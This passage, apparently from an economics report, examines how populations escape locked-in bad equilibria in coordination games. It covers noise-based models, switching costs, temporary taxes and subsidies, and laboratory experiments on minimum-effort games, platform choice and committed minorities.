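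Suppose that two A-players earn 4 each and two B-players earn 2.9 each, while in a mismatch the A-player earns 0.1 and the B-player 3, so B is strongly risk-dominant. Suppose also that players prepare A by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Someone facing a B-player can prepare A every time and refuse to play until the other seems to have prepared A too. This takes about 100 attempts on average, after which both players earn 4. If each player's signal of what the other has prepared is perfect, this strategy beats settling for B as long as each restart reduces the eventual payoff by less than about 0.4 per cent.

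Kuhle proves that with mistakes of any fixed size, the chance that both players end up on A approaches one in every equilibrium as signals become exact and the cost of a new start falls to zero. A high guaranteed chance requires very accurate signals and very low costs. With the payoffs above, it is 60 per cent if signals are wrong once in 1,000 times and a new start costs 0.01 per cent of the payoff, and 96 per cent if both figures are ten times smaller.

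The result depends on each player's power to veto a bad match. If either player can force both plans to go ahead at no cost, a B-player can do so when the other has chosen A, and every equilibrium of the ordinary stag hunt returns. The good equilibrium is again selected if forcing costs more than the 3 that a B-player could gain from it. Kuhle does not settle what happens at costs between 0 and 3, but gives an example with these payoffs in which the bad equilibrium survives when forcing costs 0.01.

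This is hard to extend to the 99 players. A lone player who prepared A and waited would need 39 others to prepare it by mistake at the same time, so the wait would be long, as in the noisy models.

In the two-player game, the effect of a switching cost depends on when players pay it. A player who prepares A every time pays only once, so waiting is worthwhile if the cost is below about 1.1, the gain over settling for B. If each of the roughly 99 abandoned attempts costs a fee, waiting is unprofitable once the fee exceeds about 0.011. A switching cost could also make the other player's mistakes rarer. If it reduced them from 1.8 to 0.55 per cent, as it does under the logit rule in the pure coordination game, the average wait would rise from about 55 attempts to 180.

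### A push that doesn't favour A

A large enough subsidy on A can move a population to A, where it stays after the subsidy ends. Two other designs temporarily make everyone's choices noisier without favouring either action, and leave the outcome to the population's own responses.

A tax on all payoffs, at the same rate for A and B, makes replies noisier, as in the games of Wolpert and colleagues. Under the logit rule, a 50 per cent tax has the same effect on choices as halving β.

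Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, use this to replace a wasteful technology with a clean one that pays slightly more. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The population starts almost entirely on the wasteful technology. The planner raises the tax, and people try the clean one more often, but the population still rests at a point where most use the wasteful one.
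2. At a critical tax rate, this resting point merges with the tipping point.
3. Slightly above that rate, both disappear, and the population moves to the only resting point left, where a minority uses the wasteful technology.
4. The planner removes the tax. The population is now on the other side of the tipping point, so it goes on to the clean technology and stays there.

In the paper's example, the share using the wasteful technology falls from 69 per cent just before the critical rate to 15 per cent just after it. The paper proves that the procedure works whenever the wasteful technology has any cost disadvantage, and that the critical rate is lower when this disadvantage is larger. The procedure also works if the population's behaviour departs somewhat from the model.

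### How much larger a switching cost makes the push

Neither design includes a switching cost. The table below gives an original calculation for a large population that plays the pure coordination game with a normal precision of β = 2. It shows how long each tax must last for the population to continue to A after the planner removes it. The tax changes payoffs but doesn't reduce the cost of switching.

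| Tax on all payoffs | Revisions per player needed, no switching cost | Same, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | never works | never works |
| 40% | 8 | never works |
| 50% | 4 | never works |
| 60% | 3 | 16 |

The switching cost raises the critical tax from 31 to 54 per cent. If people could deduct the cost from their taxable payoffs, the critical tax would rise only to about 46 per cent. The switching cost also raises the threshold that a subsidy on A must exceed, from 0.40 to 0.76 at β = 2. A planner who ignored the cost could therefore impose a heavy tax for years and see the population return to B when the tax ended.

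These figures assume the logit rule. If mistakes are uniform, the tax works only when switching is costly, because with free switching a tax on everything changes neither best replies nor mistakes. With a switching cost of δ = 0.6, a 70 per cent tax makes the payoff differences so small that a B-player who switches to A by mistake has no reason to switch back. The inertia band then runs from 0 to 79 A-players. If the 99 players choose at random 10 per cent of the time, mistakes move about 45 of them to A within some 22 periods. If the tax ends then, the population is inside the normal band, and further mistakes soon carry it to A, as before.

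People may also respond to a tax differently than either rule predicts. If they adjust their attention to the stakes, as Frydman and Nunnari's experiment suggests, their choices might stay about as precise under a tax that shrinks all payoffs. Experiments that change payoffs temporarily can test this.

### Where an even-handed push leads

Raising noise moves a population towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, which isn't always the better one. In the game that Leonardos and colleagues study, the clean technology is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, all-A has the higher payoff but all-B is risk-dominant, so the same tax would leave the population on B, or even move it there from A. Only a push that favours A, such as a subsidy, can move it from B to A.

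*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) shows how this changes when two players, or two populations, prefer different equilibria. In its example, the first player earns 10 in one equilibrium and 5 in the other, while the second earns 2 and 4. Both earn nothing if their actions don't match. The first equilibrium has the higher total, 12 against 9, but play starts near the second. The planner keeps a 50 per cent tax on the second player, raises the first player's tax from zero to 80 per cent, and then lowers it to zero again. The probability that the first player chooses the action from the higher-total equilibrium rises from 0.05 to about 0.997.

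The tax on the second player makes that player respond less to their own preference. Yang and colleagues' formula implies that if this tax were below about 31 per cent, the first player would end up back where they started. Once the first player has settled, the planner can remove the second player's tax too. They prove that varying the two players' noise in this way can reach the equilibrium with the higher total, except in games such as the stag hunt, where both players have more at stake in the other equilibrium.

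In their example, however, the switch halves the second player's payoff. The original equilibrium didn't meet the definition of lock-in used for the 99 players, because the alternative doesn't give everyone a higher payoff. Using noise to end it overrides the second player, so the case for doing so depends on whether the first player compensates the second.

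## What groups in the laboratory did

Experimenters have moved groups out of bad equilibria in several ways. Most used the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort any member chooses. High effort by everyone corresponds to all-A, and low effort by everyone to all-B.

### The same game after a different past

Romero divided 128 Purdue University students into 32 groups of four, and each group played 60 rounds. The cost of effort, c, moved gradually between −0.05 and 1.05. In half of the groups it started low, rose and then fell, and in the other half it started high, fell and then rose. At c = 0.5, each member earned $3 if all four worked hard and $0.75 if nobody did. A member who worked hard lost $1.50 if anyone else in the group didn't.

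Every group passed through that cost twice and stayed there for three rounds each time:

| Cost before it reached 0.5 | Earlier experience | Rounds in which all four chose high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising from −0.05 | none | 85% |
| Falling from 1.05 | a rise from −0.05 to 1.05 | 56% |
| Falling from 1.05 | none | 13% |
| Rising from −0.05 | a fall from 1.05 to −0.05 | 69% |

The payoffs were the same in all four cases, so the outcomes differed because of the groups' histories. The last two rows show the same groups before and after a temporary cut in the cost, which raised their success from 13 to 69 per cent.

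The cut was a push in the strict sense because it temporarily removed the low-effort equilibrium. When the cost of effort is negative, high effort pays more whatever the others do, so players could leave low effort without making a mistake or taking a risk.

The two middle rows are harder to explain. In both, the cost had just fallen from a level at which low effort was the only sensible choice. Groups that had once worked hard together did so again in 56 per cent of rounds. Romero's theory assumes that groups stay in an equilibrium for as long as it exists, so it predicts low effort in both rows. The groups that returned to high effort seem to have remembered that it was possible, and neither the theory of hysteresis nor the models with noise include that kind of memory.

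Success also made people surprisingly willing to take risks. In the groups that started with a low cost, 66 per cent of individuals still chose high effort when c had risen to 0.99. They stood to gain four cents, and to lose almost $4.50 if anyone else in the group did not choose high effort.

### Bonuses that worked as signals

A push can also work without removing the bad equilibrium. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, published in 2006, set up 58 laboratory "firms" of four employees each, in Barcelona and Cleveland. In each of 30 rounds every employee chose how many hours to work hard: 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An employee's pay, in units worth a fifth of a cent, was

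200 − 5 × own hours + B × the smallest number of hours anyone chose,

where B is a bonus rate that the experimenters set.

For the first ten rounds B was 6. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours alone lost 50 units, and one who did so along with all the others gained only 10. So moving was worthwhile only for someone at least 94 per cent sure that each colleague would move too. By the tenth round 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum of zero hours, and in 26 of those nobody was working hard.

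The experimenters then raised the bonus in most firms to 8, 10 or 14. Of the 38 firms that were stuck at zero and got an increase, 15 had all four employees at 40 hours ten rounds later, and 11 were still at zero. The largest bonus did no better than the smaller ones. At a rate of 14, 7 of 24 stuck firms got all four employees to 40 hours, compared with 8 of 14 at the two lower rates combined.

That is odd if the bonus works by changing which effort level is worth choosing. By the same calculation, the confidence an employee needs in each colleague falls from 94 per cent to about 85 per cent at a bonus rate of 8, and to 71 per cent at a rate of 14. (Brandts and Cooper give 76 for the last figure, but their payoffs imply 71.) None of the rates makes working hard alone profitable, so players who respond only to what the others did last round would have stayed at zero effort under all of them.

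Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise served mainly as a signal. All employees saw it at the same moment and could guess that the others were thinking of trying again. In each of the 38 firms, at least one employee immediately raised their hours by two steps or more. The more employees did so, the higher the firm's minimum was ten rounds later. Many of the others raised theirs once they saw colleagues working hard.

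For comparison, ten firms kept the old bonus for another ten rounds. The pause and the repeated announcement led some people to try longer hours, and average hours rose from 9 to 16. But no firm had enough people trying at once to raise its minimum, and hours fell back to their earlier level within five rounds. The same kind of experiment often succeeded when a common signal prompted people to try at the same time.

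The standard models with noise didn't reproduce the escapes. Brandts and Cooper fitted quantal response equilibrium to the early rounds, and it predicted a much smaller effect of the bonus than they observed. They also fitted a learning model in which some players anticipate how others will learn, like the strategic teachers in Masiliūnas's theory. In its simulations, hours rose a little in the round after the bonus and then fell below their old level, because the slower players brought everyone's hours back down. The simulated teachers looked only one round ahead, since fitting a version that looked two rounds ahead would have taken about twelve years of computing. Real employees may have been more patient.

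Overall, most of the gain in effort from the higher bonus remained after the bonus was cut. The bonus rate went from 14 back to 6 in ten firms, eight of which had minimum hours above zero at the time. Two of the eight stayed at 40 hours throughout, two dipped and then recovered, and four fell to lower levels. When one employee cut their hours, they raised them again if the others kept theirs steady, but the firm fell to a lower level if the others cut theirs too.

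A longer history of failure did only modest harm. Firms that had to wait twenty rounds for the bonus responded just as strongly at first, but their leaders gave up sooner when others were slow to follow. The difference was small and statistically significant only under the less cautious of two methods.

Seeing other members' choices mattered more. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, employees saw the hours of all four members. Brandts and Cooper report from related work that turnarounds are much rarer when employees see only the minimum. Others can't learn from an attempt to lead if they can't see it. In *Stand by Me* (Brandts, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), more able members could help the others. Groups were more likely to escape the trap when those members had to commit to helping than when they could decide each time.

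### Growing a group that never gets stuck

Group size has a very strong effect in this game. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from earlier experiments with seven effort levels. By the fifth round, 86 per cent of pairs had a minimum effort of 7, the best level, while only 18 per cent of groups of three did. Of the 24 groups with six or more members, 22 had a minimum of 1. Weber adds that groups that reached the worst outcome never raised their minimum afterwards.

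Counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium predicts this pattern. With two effort levels, if one member chooses low effort by mistake, low effort becomes the best reply for everyone else. Moving from low to high effort takes mistakes by at least n − 1 of the n members at about the same time, because high effort is a best reply only if all the others have chosen it. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions therefore favour low effort in any group of three or more, and escaping low effort gets harder as the group grows.

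The minimum-effort experiments provide only limited evidence against the noisy models. Those models predict that a group stuck on low effort will stay there almost all the time, and the groups did. For the 99 players in the pure coordination game, noise instead favours the better equilibrium. The stag hunt, where B is risk-dominant, is a better comparison for the minimum-effort groups.

Weber tested a way to avoid the trap. Five groups played with twelve people from the start, and the minimum effort fell to 1 in all five. Other groups started as pairs, which easily coordinated on high effort, and then grew to twelve, almost always one person at a time. Everyone knew in advance when each newcomer would join, and in nine of these groups the newcomers saw all the past minima.

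Of the nine groups that grew with newcomers who had seen the record of earlier play, three kept a minimum choice of 7 up to twelve members. Two others had minimums of 5 and 3 when they reached that size, so five of the nine did better than the groups that started large. In the other four, the minimum fell to 1 during the growth or soon after it. Three further groups grew on a similar schedule with newcomers who hadn't seen the record, and their minimums were all at 1 by the time they had eight members.

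A shared history can keep a group of twelve in an equilibrium that one careless member could destroy, but it can also make coordination worse. In one session, the minimum choice fell by one as the group grew. Members began to expect this and lowered their choices in advance, which made it happen again.

Weber says that these results give no prescription for a large group that is already stuck. They do suggest one indirect way out, which is for members to leave. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could quit their group, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that worked at full effort. These grew from small "seed" groups whose members trusted each other not to panic when somebody's effort dipped for a round. Most players who doubted at first changed their minds.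 A standard can spread in the same way if its first users deal mainly with each other, as on Ellison's ring, but here the players chose their neighbours.

### When a better platform arrives

Klein cited sixty runs without lock-in against the QWERTY story. They come from an experiment that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published in 2009. Hossain's university in Hong Kong, HKUST (2010), summarized the result as showing that the market always goes to the superior platform. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and then changed one number in the payoffs.

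Each market had four people, two of each type, such as two buyers and two sellers. A platform was worth more to a player when it had more people of the other type and fewer others of the player's own type. Each platform charged an access fee. In one version, everyone earned 9 a round after fees if all four were on platform A, and 7 if all four were on B. For the first five rounds only B was open. Then A opened too, and the players chose freely for ten rounds. Each person played three such sets of fifteen rounds.

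With the original payoffs, markets moved quickly to the better platform. In the last of the three sets, players chose it 97 per cent of the time on average across twelve markets.

These markets are unusually easy to leave, so the result is weaker evidence against lock-in than it looks. Suppose all four players are on B and one seller moves to A. Each buyer now has one seller on each platform and no competing buyer on A, so moving to A gives a buyer 7 and staying gives 2. A single deviation is therefore enough to draw in players of the other type, whereas in the game of 99 it takes 40. Mistake counting would also predict a quick exit from B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of errors from that of foresight. It does show that five rounds on an inferior platform don't create lock-in when one person can start the move.

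Heggedal and Helland then raised from 8 to 19 the payoff of a player who is on B with both members of the other type while their own competitor is on A. This situation is never an equilibrium, because the competitor does better by moving to B. The change alters no best reply, and A remains payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Yet the market no longer coordinated. Across the fifteen markets with raised payoffs, including a version with different fees, players chose the better platform only 36 per cent of the time in the last set.

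A plausible reason is that people repeat what has paid well. Somebody who stays on B when their competitor leaves earns 19, more than twice the most they could earn with everyone on A, and so keeps choosing B. Heggedal and Helland found that a player's past earnings from a platform predicted the next choice much better than a best reply to the others' past choices. They also varied the payoffs, and coordination failed about as badly when the better platform was risk-dominated as when it was risk-dominant. Risk dominance therefore didn't predict what people did in these markets, although the noisy models that select the risk-dominant equilibrium describe a much longer run than fifteen rounds.

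Most of the failing markets never settled on a platform, so these failures weren't lock-in either. Players changed platform in 27 per cent of rounds, compared with 4 per cent with the original payoffs. The order in which the platforms opened still had some influence. With the raised payoffs, players chose the better platform 28 per cent of the time if the inferior one had opened first, and 51 per cent if the better one had.

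### A minority that doesn't give way

In the noisy models, a player who strays to A soon returns to B, but an organised group can stay at A. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large such a group has to be to change a convention. In each of ten online groups, people first settled on a convention by interacting, and anyone could meet anyone else in the group. Then confederates working for the experimenters kept pushing a different convention whatever the others did. The share of confederates varied between groups.

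Small minorities of determined people changed nothing, but the established convention collapsed once their share of the group reached roughly a quarter. Both conventions were equally good, so the groups weren't stuck in a worse equilibrium. The experiment shows how many determined people it takes to overturn a convention that others follow only because everyone else does.

Limited memory is one explanation for why a committed quarter of the group is enough to change a convention. If the conventions were equally good and members chose their best reply to the whole group, half would be needed. In an original calculation similar to Sandholm's sampling model, each ordinary member follows the majority among the last few people they met. If members remember three encounters, a committed minority of about 11 per cent tips a large population. If they remember eleven, it takes about 24 per cent, and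 the figure approaches 50 as memory grows. By chance, some members meet mostly dissenters even when dissenters are a minority, and when those members switch, others meet more dissenters too.

The same method gives the size of the minority that would free a large population playing the pure coordination game, where A is better. Here the ordinary members know the share on A and follow the logit rule with β = 2, or make no errors at all:

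| Ordinary members | Committed minority needed, no switching cost | Same, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never err | 40% | 52% |
| Logit rule, β = 2 | 9% | 17% |

Together, a committed minority of 9 per cent and errors at β = 2 quickly move a very large population out of the locked-in equilibrium, though neither would do so alone in any reasonable time. A switching cost nearly doubles the committed minority needed, because each ordinary player then needs a stronger reason to follow. The committed players also have to hold out until the others have moved, and while they wait each earns much less than a B-player, a loss that the experimenters covered in the laboratory.

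In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) left it to the participants to change a norm. People's preferences drifted slowly, so that a norm which had suited the group came to harm it, and anyone who broke the norm was penalised. Many groups kept the harmful norm. A threshold model, in which people abandon the norm once they expect enough others to do so, predicted correctly in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon it. Most groups did so when measures helped everyone understand the gain from changing. As with the bonuses, people lacked confidence that the others would move, and those who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk.

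### An experiment with a price for switching

In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey charged people a fee for changing action, which none of the experiments described so far did. They studied pairs who had not yet coordinated, rather than a locked-in population.

Two players each have two platforms. Two of the four combinations are compatible and can succeed, but at the start neither player knows which. If the current combination doesn't work, exactly one player has to switch. If both switch, they land on the other incompatible combination and both pay the switching cost. Each player would therefore like the other to switch.

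The symmetric solution is for both to switch with the same probability p. Let G be the value of reaching a compatible combination now, compared with failing and trying again. Switching works if the other player stays, and staying works if the other switches, so the two are equally good when (1 − p)G − δ = pG, which gives

p = ½ × (1 − δ/G).

When switching is free, each player switches with probability p = 1/2. A switching cost δ lowers p, and with it the chance that exactly one player switches, 2p(1 − p). If δ is half of G, the gain from coordinating, p falls to 1/4 and the chance that exactly one player switches falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent per attempt.

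Ballard and Boosey let people set p directly, so the researchers could observe it instead of estimating it from many choices. When compatible platforms always succeeded, people who knew they were on incompatible ones behaved very much as the theory predicts, switching less when switching cost more. When compatible platforms could fail by chance, a switching cost made people less likely to switch at the start, but a large cost deterred them no more than a small one. They also overreacted to runs of failure and sometimes left platforms that were probably compatible.

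The most useful finding for lock-in concerns people who had already succeeded with a compatible pair. Nobody gains by leaving such a pair, so any switch away from it counts as an error in the noisy models. These switches were rare on average, but a fair number of people kept some chance of switching. They tended to score lower on a test of careful reasoning. They also switched more after a chance failure and less as they gained experience, whereas errors in the models are independent and do not become rarer over time.

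The experiment supports the idea that people weigh a switching fee when they change deliberately, which is consistent with the logit rule but not with uniform mistakes. It doesn't show whether the fee makes the first moves away from an established convention rarer, or whether it would keep those who made them from going back. Both effects matter for the 99 players, the first by making escape harder and the second by making it easier.

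### What sessions of this length can test

In most of these experiments, groups escaped through an outside change or organised deviation. Romero's groups needed a payoff change that removed the bad equilibrium, the laboratory firms needed a common signal, and Centola's groups needed people instructed to deviate. One person's unplanned move could have been enough only in the platform markets, where everyone saw the new platform open, which was itself a signal.

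The laboratory sessions were too short to show that individual errors never free a group. In the pure coordination game with nine players and uniform mistakes at ε = 0.1, the expected wait to leave all-B is 1,556 rounds. Such a group has a 4 per cent chance of escaping in 60 rounds and a 12 per cent chance in 200, the length of Lim and Neary's sessions in Hong Kong. With 14 players the wait is about 30,000 rounds. If ten groups of 14 stayed on B for a whole session, the result would be equally consistent with history fixing the outcome permanently and with noise determining it in the long run.

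Small groups can escape within a session, but the main disagreement is about how the time to escape grows with population size, and an experiment with one group size can't measure that. Experimenters would have to run the same game with groups of several sizes, all small enough to escape sometimes. Even then, the estimate from groups of six or ten would have to hold for a market of millions, where people see only part of what others do.

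Error rates in the laboratory also change during a session. Lim and Neary's subjects made fewer errors with experience, as did Ballard and Boosey's, and a falling error rate lengthens the wait to escape an equilibrium far more than one might expect. But several of Weber's groups lowered their effort in the last two rounds, when they knew the end was near. The first and last rounds are therefore both poor samples of how people behave in a convention that has lasted for years.

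A 200-round session could still test the effect of a switching cost if the group is small enough. The table shows the wait, calculated for this report, for nine players who start on B in the pure coordination game, meaning the expected number of rounds until at least five of them are on A. With uniform mistakes, all nine players reconsider at once in each round, while with the logit rule they reconsider one at a time, with nine turns per round.

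| Kind of error | Wait, no cost | Wait, δ = 0.6 | Chance of escape in 200 rounds, no cost | Same, δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, ε = 0.1 | 1,556 rounds | about 220 | 12% | 60% |
| Logit, β = 2 | about 94 | about 1,700 | 88% | 11% |

With ten groups in each condition, about one group should escape from B without the fee and six with it if errors are uniform. If costly errors are rarer, about nine should escape without the fee and one with it. The groups would have to start on B without a new signal, since an announcement alone can prompt people to experiment, as it did in the firms whose bonus stayed the same. Members would also have to see each other's choices only after making their own, and have no way to talk. Otherwise a group could escape by organising, and the time it took would not be evidence about noise.
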